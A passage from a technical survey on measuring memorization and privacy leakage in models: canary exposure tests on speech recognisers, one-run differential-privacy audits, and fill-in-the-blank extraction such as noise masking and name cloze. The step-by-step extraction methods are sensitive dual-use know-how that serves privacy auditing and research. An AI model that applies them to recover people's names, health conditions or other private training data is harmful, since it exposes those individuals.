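4. Make another 20,000 recordings by the same recipe and keep them out of training.
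5. After fine-tuning, rank each canary's character error rate among those of the 20,000 held-out recordings. The maximum exposure is log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits.

Counting characters gives credit for near misses. If the recogniser writes "marbel" for "marble", the whole word counts as wrong, but the character error rate is only 33%.

Both recognisers first learned from a large collection of untranscribed speech, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on LibriSpeech for 20,000 steps. A model that had never trained on fast speech had a character error rate close to 1 on the canaries, meaning its transcripts needed about one edit per character. The models fine-tuned with canaries transcribed the planted recordings accurately but failed on the held-out ones. Exposure rose with the number of insertions, and with 16 insertions the larger model almost always reached the maximum exposure.

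*Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (Wang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, repeated the test on a recogniser of the larger size. Canaries inserted only once had an average exposure of 4.8. Twenty unmemorized canaries would average about 1.4, with a standard error of 0.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. However, the model processed even these canaries many times, because 20,000 steps at 512 recordings per step amount to about 36 passes over LibriSpeech.

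The tester in these experiments plays the model the exact recording it was trained on. High exposure therefore shows that the model has stored a link between that sound and those words, but not that someone without the recording could recover the words.

### Recognisers fused with a language model

Many recognisers work together with a separate language model, which helps to choose between words that sound alike. The language model can train on text that the recogniser itself never processed, and this text can leak through the transcripts. Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, tested for such leaks at Google. Their system picks the transcript y with the highest value of

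log Pr(y | audio) − λ₂ log Pr(y | recogniser's internal language model) + λ₁ log Pr(y | separate language model)

The second term removes what the recogniser itself has learned about which word sequences are likely, so that this doesn't count twice. The researchers tuned the weights λ₁ and λ₂ for accuracy on ordinary voice searches.

The canaries were sequences of six random letters, such as "o e g d b u", of which there are about 309 million. The researchers planted 16,384 of them once, 8,192 twice, and so on down to 512 that they planted 32 times. Only the language model trained on them, among the transcripts of about 300 million recordings. For comparison, they trained another language model on different random letters in the same format. They then had a synthetic voice read the canaries to the fused system and counted the errors:

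| Language model | Error rate, canaries never planted | Error rate, canaries planted once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| 70 million weights, trained on other letters | 23.6% | 24.2% |
| 9 million weights, trained on canaries | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| 30 million weights, trained on canaries | 22.1% | 21.4% |
| 70 million weights, trained on canaries | 23.0% | 21.2% |
| 130 million weights, trained on canaries | 23.5% | 20.8% |

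Most of the improvement over the system without a language model came from learning the format. With 70 million weights, memorizing the particular letters lowered the error rate further, from 24.2% to 21.2%. This estimate is rough, because another model that Huang and colleagues trained with essentially the same settings had an error rate of 20.5%. The gap between the two columns grew with model size, which fits the usual finding that larger models memorize more. The language model had far fewer chances to learn a canary than the LibriSpeech recognisers, since it made fewer than three passes over its data.

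To test individual sequences for membership, the researchers had to make the audio unclear enough for the language model to affect the transcript. They left the first part of each sequence clear, added noise to the rest, and flagged the sequence as a member if the transcript was completely correct. For canaries inserted once, the attack identified 18% of members with 58% precision when half the candidates were members. For canaries inserted eight times, it identified about 50% with about 80% precision.

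Those figures imply that the attack wrongly flagged about 13% of non-members in both cases, the same share of sequences that a model trained on neither set got right. For sequences planted once, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct if one candidate in a hundred were a member. The experiment is good evidence that text leaks from the language model into the transcripts, but the attack would be a poor basis for accusing anyone of using a particular text.

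Newer recognisers use a large language model to write the transcript. *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models* (Liu, 2025) presents the first measurements of unintended memorization in these systems.

### Canaries that are easier to detect

Developers of large language models have often planted random tokens and concluded that their models memorize little. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that such tests understate leakage because random tokens are not what a model memorizes most easily. They took 1,000 ordinary passages as openings and added a secret, usually a single token, to each. They compared several ways to choose it:

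- **Random.** Any token from the vocabulary.
- **Rare token.** One of the least common tokens in the fine-tuning data.
- **Rare pair.** Two tokens that are unlikely to follow each other.
- **Model-based.** The token that the model considers least likely after the opening.
- **New token.** A token added to the vocabulary for this purpose, which occurs nowhere else. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) had used a similar idea, with existing tokens that the fine-tuning data didn't contain.

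A language model has a separate list of numbers for each token, and training mainly changes the lists for tokens that appear in the training data. A new token's list therefore changes very little unless its canary was in that data.

The researchers fine-tuned ten models on conversations in which people describe themselves, with each canary appearing about once, and used a simple loss threshold as the attack. Each cell below contains the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate, first when training computed the loss only on the secret and then when it computed the loss on the whole text:

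| Model | Random | Rare pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.4%; 1.0% | 20.2%; 2.8% | 42.4%; 1.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6%; 3.6% | 50.8%; 19.6% | 43.0%; 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2%; 0.8% | 19.2%; 10.0% | 49.6%; 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.8%; 1.4% | 25.8%; 17.0% | 46.0%; 11.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2%; 1.6% | 52.4%; 8.4% | 28.2%; 0.8% |

Panda and colleagues describe their canaries as consistently better than random ones. When the loss is computed on the secret alone, this holds for rare tokens and rare pairs on all ten models. New tokens did best on most models but worse than random canaries on Llama. Raising the learning rate on Llama from 0.00002 to 0.00005 nearly doubled the detection rate for new tokens, to 54.6%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

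The training objective mattered even more than the choice of secret. Pretraining computes the loss on the whole text, and under that objective random canaries were close to undetectable on every model. A developer who plants random tokens during pretraining and detects none of them therefore learns little about how much of a more memorable text the model would leak. On the other hand, real customer emails don't contain tokens invented for the test, so a 50% detection rate for new tokens doesn't estimate the risk to those emails.

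Mitchell and colleagues looked for canaries that are unusual but still resemble real data. They had a language model write emails at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common in its output. Membership inference worked best on text written at high temperatures, but moderate temperatures (0.8 to 1.5) worked best when the attacker had to recover the last 10 tokens of a canary from the first 50.

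The best canary also depends on what the developer releases. Some companies keep the fine-tuned model private and publish only text it generates. *The Canary's Echo* found that canaries designed for attacking the model are a poor choice for testing such text. Mitchell and colleagues tested for leaks through generated text by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 generated emails and looking for the original canaries in it. The attack was weaker than one on the original model, but it recovered the endings of some canaries.

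### Secrets that the input already contains

In fine-tuning, developers often mask the input from the loss, so the model uses the instruction and any attached documents but is trained only to predict the answer. In their October 2026 study, Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI tested how this masking affects canaries. They had found that GPT-OSS-20B memorized a four-digit code only when the input did not show it, and further experiments help to explain why.

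The model was trained to classify customers' questions to a bank. Each of the 64 canaries added a customer's name and a code to both the question and the answer. After the canaries had appeared 64 times with the code visible, the researchers put a different code in the question, and the model wrote the new code every time. It had evidently learned to copy the code from the question without linking the original code to the customer.

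They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also takes images. Each canary was a screenshot containing a code such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, and the model had to output the code. They then covered the code and ranked it among 20,000 candidates, so the maximum exposure was again 14.3. Median exposure was only 1.39 after 128 appearances if the code had been visible in training, but reached the maximum after four if it had been hidden.

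Between these extremes, they showed the code in disguise and told the model how to convert it. They could shift every character along the alphabet or the digits, or reverse the order of characters within blocks. After four appearances, these were some of the results:

| Code in the training screenshot | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| Shifted by one place | 1.62 |
| Shifted by four places | 3.05 |
| Shifted by four places and reversed in blocks of eight | 8.76 |
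| Hidden | 14.29 |

The harder it was to work out the code from the screenshot, the more the model memorized. This is probably because a model that can copy the code from the screenshot already has almost no loss on it, so training does little to make the model memorize it.

The same reasoning probably applies to speech, where a clear recording resembles a visible code and a recording at four times the normal speed resembles a disguised one. The error rate can't reveal memorization of easy recordings, but normal-speed canaries may also have low exposure because the model memorizes them less. Jagielski and colleagues did find strong memorization at normal speed, though only for canaries with 20 copies and after hundreds of passes. Fast canaries may give a fair idea of what happens to mumbled or noisy recordings but probably overstate the risk for clear ones.

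In the screenshot tests, adding canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times raised the median exposure of canaries that appeared once from 4.11 to 6.99. The speech tests also mixed canaries with different insertion counts, so the average of 4.8 for a single insertion might have been lower without the frequent ones.

### From detected canaries to a lower bound on epsilon

Developers who train with differential privacy can prove an upper limit on ε, and canaries provide a lower limit. Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. If the outcome is that an attack flags the canary, this means that

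ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) ÷ false positive rate)

To allow for sampling error, *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper one for the false positive rate. Suppose a tester trains 1,000 models with a canary and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 300 of the first group and 10 of the second. The measured rates are 30% and 1%, which would give ε ≥ ln 30, or 3.4. With 95% confidence overall, the true positive rate is at least 27.2% and the false positive rate at most 1.83%. If δ is negligible, the valid bound is ε ≥ ln(27.2 ÷ 1.83), or 2.7.

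Hardly anyone can afford to train 2,000 models for this. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use many canaries in one model instead:

1. Make a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Score all the canaries. Guess "included" for those with the highest scores and "excluded" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
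4. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a canary is included are even. The trained model can shift them to at most e^ε to 1, so each guess is correct with a probability of at most

e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1)

This is 50% for ε = 0, 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4.

All the canaries affect the same weights, so their scores are not independent. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for privacy audits, warns that this undermines confidence intervals based on resampling the canaries. The proof by Steinke and colleagues relies instead on the independence of the coin flips. Even if the tester knows the trained model and the results of all the earlier flips, the odds on the next one are at most e^ε to 1. If δ is zero, the number of correct guesses is therefore no more likely to reach any given total than the number of heads in the same number of tosses of a coin that lands heads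 with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are correct. If each guess had an 83.6% chance of being right, a result at least this good would have a probability of 5%. Solving e^ε ÷ (e^ε + 1) = 0.836 gives ε = 1.6, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.6. The same calculation for other results, ignoring δ, gives:

| Correct guesses out of 100 | ε if the observed share were exact | Lower bound with 95% confidence |
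|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 75 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | no limit | 3.5 |

With 900 correct guesses out of 1,000, the bound would rise from 1.6 to 2.0.

The number of guesses limits what an audit can detect. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes an audit of an algorithm after researchers had deliberately removed the noise that protects privacy. All 100 guesses were correct, yet the p-value for the claim that ε was 4 was 0.168, so the audit couldn't reject the claim. Rejecting it would have taken at least 166 correct guesses in a row.

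### What one-run audits have found

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven upper limit of 4 on the privacy parameter ε. With access to the weights at every training step, they found that ε was at least 1.8.

Panda and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds of this kind for language models when the tester sees only the final model's probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small with a proven limit of 4, included about half of 1,000 canaries, and made 100 guesses. The bound for new tokens averaged 0.97. In the best of four settings it was 1.24, which corresponds to about 85 correct guesses. For random tokens the average was 0.09, practically no evidence of leakage. Each canary took part in about 100 training steps. When they cut this to about one, the bound was zero even for new tokens.

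If the measured lower bound is 1 and the proven limit is 4, the true value could be anywhere between them. The attack may be weak, the proven limit may be higher than necessary, or the statistical method may lose information. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) notes that the one-run method can fall short of the true value even for the simplest private algorithm, which adds normally distributed noise to a result. Better canaries narrow the gap somewhat. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) adjusts images so that training on them leaves a stronger trace, and reports higher bounds on image classifiers, although the gains are inconsistent when the proven limit is as strict as 1. The result is decisive only if the lower bound exceeds the proven limit, in which case the proof or the code contains an error, apart from a 5% risk of a false alarm.

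All these audits require the tester to add canaries before training. Rossi et al. (2025), in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers*, propose auditing trained models using random strings that are common in training data, such as cryptographic keys and shortened web links. A tester can generate any number of new strings in the same format and compare the model's behaviour on them with its behaviour on those in the training data.

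## Fill-in-the-blank attacks on speech recognisers

Fill-in-the-blank attacks try to recover the training material itself, whereas membership and canary tests measure traces that training leaves in a model's behaviour. On a speech recogniser, a fill-in-the-blank attack needs only the ordinary transcript. Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google introduced one such attack, called noise masking, in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022). The tester replaces one word of a recording with noise or silence and reads what the recogniser writes in its place.

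"Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It" describes noise masking as the first method to show that a trained recogniser leaks information about its training data. Miao and colleagues had already published a membership attack on speech recognisers in 2019, but it only identified speakers whose recordings were in the training data. Noise masking was probably the first attack to recover words from that data.

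### How to run the attack

The target was a Conformer, one of the most accurate designs of its day, which had trained on LibriSpeech's audiobook recordings for about 100,000 steps. The attack goes as follows:

1. Pick a pattern that predicts where the sensitive word will be. Amid and colleagues used "mister", which in English novels usually comes before a surname. Someone looking for addresses could use "apartment", which usually comes before a number.
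2. Collect transcripts that contain the pattern. LibriSpeech has about 9,600 with "mister" and a name in its training set and 111 in its test set.
3. Get a recording of each transcript, either the original or one by a text-to-speech program.
4. Align the words with the audio. A second recogniser receives the correct transcript and works out when each word starts and ends.
5. Replace the name with silence or noise, along with 100 milliseconds on each side, because the sound of a word spills over into its neighbours.
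6. Play the altered recording to the target and compare its transcript with the original one.

In one example, the narrator says "mister soames was somehow", the tester removes "soames", and the recogniser writes "mister havisham was somehow". Havisham is the wrong name, but it appears in the training set. Amid and colleagues therefore use two measures. The true-name rate is the share of gaps that the recogniser fills with the name the narrator said, and the any-name rate is the share it fills with any name from the training set. To list the training-set names, they took the words that follow "mister", "miss" and similar titles in the training transcripts and filtered out common words, which left 3,622 names.

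The experiments covered four settings, combining training or test transcripts with real or synthetic voices. The real test voices came from people outside the training set, and the synthetic voices were two male and two female. The settings correspond to testers with different resources. A developer checking a model before release has the training recordings. Someone with a training transcript with the name blacked out would have to use a synthetic voice. An outsider with neither can only try sentences that resemble the training data.

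### Results with silence

| Setting | True name | Any name | Share of written names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 11.8% | 55.2% | 21% |
| Training transcripts, synthetic voices | 1.6% | 32.0% | 5% |
| Test recordings | 0.9% | 49.1% | 2% |
| Test transcripts, synthetic voices | 1.9% | 35.8% | 5% |

The last column is the true-name rate divided by the any-name rate.

The any-name rate is almost as high on test recordings, which the model never trained on, as on training recordings. With synthetic voices, it is slightly higher for the test transcripts. A high rate is therefore not evidence that a particular recording was in the training set. It shows that the recogniser learned to put a name after "mister" and learned many names that fit. Any common English surname is likely to be on a list of 3,622 names from novels.

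The names came from the training data, since a version of the model trained without titled names filled only 0.5% of the gaps with one. But the model reused a small set of names, filling about 5,300 gaps in the training recordings with 457 different names, an average of about 12 uses each. Of these names, 41 follow other titles in the training transcripts but never "mister", which suggests that the recogniser had learned names as a general category. An unusual surname in a gap could still be a real leak if only one person in the training data had it, but Amid and colleagues don't report how rare the extracted names were.

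The true-name rate of 11.8% on training recordings is much better evidence of memorization. On the test recordings, which indicate how often the model would be right by luck or from context, it was right only once. At a rate of 11.8%, it would have been expected to get 12 or 13 names right, and the probability of getting at most one would be about 1 in 40,000. Dong and colleagues found that LibriSpeech's test recordings sound different from its training recordings, but that is less of a problem here than in a membership test, because a difference in microphones doesn't help the model identify a missing name.

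The test rates are very imprecise. With 111 transcripts, a single hit changes the rate by almost a percentage point, and the published percentages fit a total of 106 queries rather than 111. One hit in 106 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

With synthetic voices, the attack did no better on training transcripts than on test transcripts, at 1.6% against 1.9% (two hits). The test set is too small to rule out a slight advantage, but nearly all of the 11.8% evidently depends on playing the model audio very close to what it trained on, rather than just knowing the rest of the sentence.

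This limits who could use the attack, because a person who has the original recording can usually hear the name by listening to it. The main exception is an edited recording. If a broadcaster bleeps out a witness's name before publishing an interview, but a developer trains on the unedited version, anyone could play the published interview to the recogniser to try to recover the name. For an outsider without such a recording, the figures near 2% apply, and these are no higher than the model achieves by guessing.

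The paper's abstract presents the outsider's setting as a success, with a true-name rate of 2.5% and an any-name rate of 47.7% for synthetic voices reading test transcripts. These figures are averages over five kinds of noise, whereas the 11.8% and 55.2% the abstract gives for training recordings were measured with silence. A correct name in a test sentence also can't have been memorised from that sentence, so the 2.5% estimates how often the recogniser guesses right.

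### One recording or a whole book

A high true-name rate doesn't prove that the model memorized the tested recording. LibriSpeech usually contains many short recordings of the same narrator reading the same book, and a character called Soames may occur in dozens of them. The recogniser could have learned that this voice often says "Soames". It would then fill the gap correctly even if the developer had left only the tested recording out of training. Under both explanations, a synthetic voice would spoil the attack, so the four settings can't distinguish between them.

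Whether the model learned about single recordings or about the narrator or book hardly matters to a person whose name it reveals, but it does matter for a claim about one record. To find out, a tester could randomly hold back some of each narrator's recordings before training, then mask the names in both the held-back recordings and those used for training. If the model filled in the true name equally often in both groups, it would have learned about the narrator or the book rather than about single recordings.

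### Noise type and gap length

Amid and colleagues also filled the gaps with five kinds of noise. They first made each gap as long as the missing name, as in the results above, and then repeated the test with a fixed length of 100 milliseconds. Each cell contains the true-name rate and then the any-name rate on training recordings:

| Sound in the gap | As long as the name | 100 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
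| Silence | 11.8%; 55.2% | 6.3%; 30.1% |
| Car | 7.3%; 47.7% | 0.9%; 6.6% |
| Café | 7.9%; 50.4% | 1.2%; 8.4% |
| Music | 9.0%; 62.1% | 5.3%; 40.2% |
| Kitchen | 7.7%; 47.2% | 0.4%; 4.3% |
| Podcast | 7.5%; 53.9% | 0.9%; 12.4% |

Using silence recovered the most true names from real training recordings but the fewest when synthetic voices read the same transcripts, at 1.6% against 2.5% to 3.0% for the noises. The best sound therefore depends on the voice, and a tester who tries only one sound could underestimate the leak.

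Music produced the most names overall, and the podcast produced the most different names, 595. Some of the podcast names may not be leaks, because a podcast contains speech and the recogniser may have transcribed a partly audible word as a name that sounds like it.

Once a silent gap no longer matched the length of the name, its exact length made no difference. At six fixed lengths between 100 and 1,500 milliseconds, the true-name rate stayed between 6.0% and 6.5% and the any-name rate between 29% and 31%. A gap of the wrong length mainly made the recogniser less likely to write a name at all. When it did write one, it was right about 21% of the time whether or not the length matched. The figures therefore don't support the idea that the right length helps by ruling out names that would hardly fit, such as "Abercrombie" in a third of a second.

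Amid and colleagues say that the noises follow similar trends to silence at fixed lengths. But at 100 milliseconds, the true-name rate fell by a factor of 7 to 19 for every noise except music. A tenth of a second of kitchen noise may be too short for the recogniser to treat as a missing word. A tester who doesn't know how long the name was should therefore start with silence or music.

### Encoders that trained on audio alone

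A speech encoder outputs lists of numbers instead of text, so a tester can't read a name directly from its output. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) turned the encoder into a recogniser by fine-tuning it on other recordings with transcripts, then ran noise masking on the recogniser.

The researchers pretrained an encoder with 600 million weights for a million steps on LibriLight, a large collection of untranscribed audiobooks, then fine-tuned it on LibriSpeech for 10,000 steps. The two collections overlap, so a correct name could have come from the fine-tuning transcripts rather than the pretraining audio. To rule this out, they made a second version of the fine-tuning data without any recording in which a name follows "mister", "miss" or "misses". They then tested the model on about 1,000 of the removed recordings. The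 encoder had processed their audio in pretraining, but the model had never trained on their transcripts.

Each cell below contains the result for LibriSpeech's "clean" recordings and then for its "other" recordings, which are harder to transcribe. The precision column is for an attacker who may decline to answer:

| Fine-tuning data | Sound in the gap | True name | Any name | True-name precision |
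|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of LibriSpeech | Five noises | 2.7%; 2.6% | 11.9%; 14.2% | 4.7%; 4.0% |
| All of LibriSpeech | Silence | 1.4%; 1.5% | 6.5%; 9.3% | 2.5%; 2.6% |
| Without titled names | Five noises | 1.6%; 1.5% | 10.8%; 13.8% | 2.1%; 3.0% |
| Without titled names | Silence | 1.1%; 1.0% | 4.9%; 7.3% | 8.5%; 7.6% |

The most important figures are the 1.6% and 1.5% for noise after fine-tuning without titled names. In that case the model sometimes wrote the right name even though it had never trained on the written names from these recordings. Pretraining helps explain this, because it teaches the encoder to fill in hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. Fine-tuning then teaches the model how to spell the sounds it predicts.

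The rates are much lower than in the 2022 experiment, and the real gap is wider than the table shows, because a recording counted as a success if any of the five noises produced the right name. Jagielski and colleagues point out that training a recogniser from scratch takes far more passes over its data than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning on other recordings also weakens what the encoder memorized earlier, just as exposure fell in the LibriSpeech canary experiment once the canaries were no longer in the training data. When pretraining lasted 20,000 steps instead of a million, the attack recovered only 0.1% to 0.2% of true names, although the recogniser was also much less accurate.

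The evidence that these hits come from memorization is weaker than for the 2022 model. The attack recovered no true names from the test recordings, which the researchers explain by saying that a model can't exactly complete data it has never seen. But the 2022 recogniser completed a few names in unseen sentences, by luck or from context. The test set was also small, with only 35 clean and 54 other recordings, judging by the percentages. A model that could guess 1.5% of names without memorization would still have a one-in-four chance of getting all 89 wrong.

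A better control is an encoder pretrained without the recordings that contain titled names. Its any-name rate stayed about the same, at 10.0% on clean and 12.0% on other recordings, but its true-name rate was 0% and 0.3%. The correct names therefore very probably came from the removed audio. However, because the researchers removed every recording with a titled name, the original model may have learned the names from other passages of the same book.

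### Letting the attacker abstain

An attacker who wants to act on a name cares less about how many names the attack recovers than about how many of its answers are right. Jagielski and colleagues therefore let the attacker decline to answer, which they call abstaining, and measured precision on the remaining cases. They used two rules:

- Discard a transcript if it contains only the words around the gap. If the recogniser writes "mister has lyme disease", there is nothing to learn.
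- Try several noises and keep an answer only if more than one of them produces the same transcript.

All the best results used the first rule, sometimes with the second. For silence and the model fine-tuned without titled names, abstaining raised precision from about 1% to 8.5% on the "clean" recordings and 7.6% on the "other" recordings. The paper's text reports a precision of over 12% for silence, but no precision for true names in its table is that high.

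Even at 8.5% precision, about 11 out of 12 answers are wrong. The figure also somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the researchers report whichever filtering rule worked best in each case, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one to use. All the tested recordings were also in the pretraining data. If only one in ten had been, and the attacker had kept the same share of answers for the rest, precision would have fallen to about 1%, not counting lucky guesses.

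However, most of the answers that survived the filter contained no name from the list, and the attacker could have discarded them. Dividing the true-name rate by the any-name rate suggests that an attacker who kept only answers with a recognisable name after "mister" would have been right about 22% of the time on clean recordings and 14% on the others. These estimates rest on roughly ten correct names.

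### Newer recognisers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the name test on a newer speech model with known training data. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 attack as earlier work but tests for membership instead. Its method has an audio language model write questions about a recording, then measures how confidently the model answers them. When the researchers controlled which recordings were used in fine-tuning, the AUC was at most 0.60 under their standard settings.

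Newer recognisers fill gaps, but they can do so without having memorised anything. In the tests reported in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, a widely used open model, produced words for 61.9% of silent clips. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) silenced words and short phrases in three public collections and had six recent models transcribe the rest. They also measured how much the probability of each word depended on the missing sound. Of the fifth of words that depended on it least, 76% to 83% still appeared in the transcript, compared with about 1% of the fifth that depended on it most. Context probably supplied many of the surviving words, and faint traces of others may have remained at the edges of the gap. A tester who masks ordinary words will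 therefore get a high success rate whether or not the model leaks training data, so the missing word has to be hard to guess.

For that reason, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, masked numbers. The team, at the voice AI company Hume AI, silenced each number with a margin of 120 milliseconds, along with any other mention of it in the same clip, and tested 11 open recognisers. On LibriSpeech's test recordings, the top models restored about 40% of the missing numbers. The team also compared VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, with recordings of the parliament from June 2026, after all the models had finished training. These are the shares of numbers that six of the models restored:

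| Recogniser | VoxPopuli test recordings | Recordings from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Moonshine-Streaming | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The two columns contain different speeches, and most of the gaps between them amount to a few clips. For a fairer comparison, the team used cloned voices of speakers from the 2026 recordings to read the VoxPopuli sentences. Only Cohere-Transcribe and Canary-Qwen restored significantly more numbers from the original VoxPopuli recordings than from the cloned-voice versions.

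Some of the missing numbers are partly predictable from the text, so guessing may explain some of the successes, but it can't explain all of them. When Lebryk and colleagues looked only at the 62 of 92 numbers that were hardest to predict from the text, Cohere-Transcribe's success rate rose from 27% to 36%. Their blog post, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, gives an example of a number that is harder to guess. The speaker mentions "the 2011 draft budget" with the year silenced, and one of the 11 models still wrote 2011, though a single success like that could be luck.

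The voice also made a difference. For Cohere-Transcribe, the original audio around the gap raised the log-probability of the missing number by 1.52 per character compared with a silent clip. The increase was 1.26 when a clone of another VoxPopuli test speaker read the same sentence, 0.92 with a clone of a 2026 speaker and 0.54 with a stock voice. A link between one person's voice and one sentence can't explain the 1.26, because the cloned speaker was never the original one. The model seems to respond to the general sound of the benchmark's recordings.

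None of this establishes a leak of training data, because the recordings are test data and it is not known whether the developers trained on them. Lebryk and colleagues say the cause could be memorization, test data that got into training, or developers choosing the model version with the best benchmark score. An earlier paper from the same company, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026), was less cautious and called such results evidence of "audio-level memorization". It describes silencing names as well as numbers but gives no separate rate for names.

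An attacker can also draw out a hidden word by saying a word that sounds like it, instead of leaving a gap. Züfle and Niehues (2026) tested this in *When Helpful Context Leaks*. If a confidential project is called Nexus, for example, a speaker can say "Texas" and see whether the recogniser writes "Nexus". They tried 679 such pairs on two speech models, placing the secret word in the prompt, in the fine-tuning data or in both. Fine-tuning made leaks from the prompt much more common, but leakage was close to zero with nothing in the prompt. The models had made only two passes over the fine-tuning data, and they also received a clear recording of a different word, which makes them less likely to fall back on memorized text than silence does.

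## Fill-in-the-blank attacks on text and image models

Fill-in-the-blank attacks also work on text and images. As with speech, the model may fill a gap correctly because it learned the answer from other records or inferred it from the surrounding content. The strength of most of the experiments below depends on how well the researchers measured these two effects.

### How to make the gap

BERT, a Google language model from 2018, learned by filling in words hidden at random in ordinary text, using the words on both sides. A tester can hide a word in the same way, as in the invented sentence "Mrs. Anna Keller is a patient with ____". The model then assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, say 6% to "pain", 4% to "diabetes" and 1% to "asthma". If Keller has asthma, the tester needs to compare that 1% with the probability the model gives "asthma" after other patients' names.

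A chatbot writes from left to right, so the tester gives it a passage with a blank and asks for the missing word. Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, call this a name cloze. In one of their examples, the chatbot has to name someone who comes through a door, "dressed and hatted", with a cup of tea. Nothing in the sentence suggests the answer, Gerty.

Prefix completion leaves out the ending of a training text. The tester usually takes 100 tokens, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can multiply those of the 50 correct tokens to get the chance of the exact ending, without generating any text. If each token has a probability of 90%, that chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

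Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Meta's Llama 1 13B completes one passage exactly as the book does 14.3% of the time. But if the model picks the most likely token at each step, its version differs slightly from the book, so a tester who checked only that version for an exact match would find no leak. The chance that the model produces either the exact text or one of two close versions is 35.8%.

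With images, the tester covers a region, such as the black swan in a photograph of a lake. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, can keep the visible part fixed and fill in the rest, which is called inpainting. The tester then compares the filled-in region with the original. An image encoder turns pictures into lists of numbers and can't paint, so the tester instead gives it a crop of the water and finds other photographs with similar numbers. If those photographs show black swans, the crop has revealed the missing object.

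### Patients' conditions in a clinical BERT

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested whether someone who knew a patient's name could recover the patient's conditions. They trained BERT models on 1.2 million hospital notes about 27,906 patients. The notes had no real names, so the researchers gave each patient a random one. They then used a template like the Keller sentence and ranked conditions by how well they fitted the gap, comparing only conditions with the same number of tokens.

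The table shows the AUC for separating conditions a patient has from conditions the patient doesn't have. One column uses a list of conditions from billing codes, and the other uses a list from the text of the notes.

| Ranking | Billing codes | Conditions in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| How common each condition is | 0.926 | 0.933 |
| BERT base | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| BERT large | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| BERT base, patient's name added to every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
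| BERT base, trained only on sentences like the template | 0.614 | 0.784 |

The baseline in the first row ranks conditions by how many patients have them. This ranking is the same for every patient but scores far above 0.65, so an AUC of 0.65 is not by itself evidence of a leak. High blood pressure ranks above a rare disease for everyone, which is often correct. The counts came from the same hospital notes, which helps the baseline, although counts from another hospital would probably be similar.

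A model that loses to this baseline could still hold a faint trace of individual patients, along with a poor estimate of how common each condition is. To remove the effect of how common the conditions are, the tester has to compare patients on one condition at a time. Lehman and colleagues came close to this by training a separate classifier on the model's internal values for each of 200 conditions. The average AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58, depending on the model and on how rare the conditions were, so there was little sign of a link between names and conditions.

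They also had the models generate text freely. When the clinical model's sentences contained both a patient's name and a condition, the patient had that condition 23.5% of the time, compared with 12.2% for an ordinary BERT that had never trained on the notes. The researchers couldn't tell whether the difference came from memorized pairs or from the clinical model having better learned which conditions are common in that hospital.

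The experiment is weak evidence about other hospitals and newer models. Only 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a patient's surname, and the researchers warn that models generating text from left to right may memorize more.

### Names missing from novels

Chang and colleagues ran the name cloze on 571 works of fiction. From each they drew 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other names. They told the models to guess even when unsure. These are some of the shares of names that two OpenAI models of 2023 got right:

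| Passages from | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
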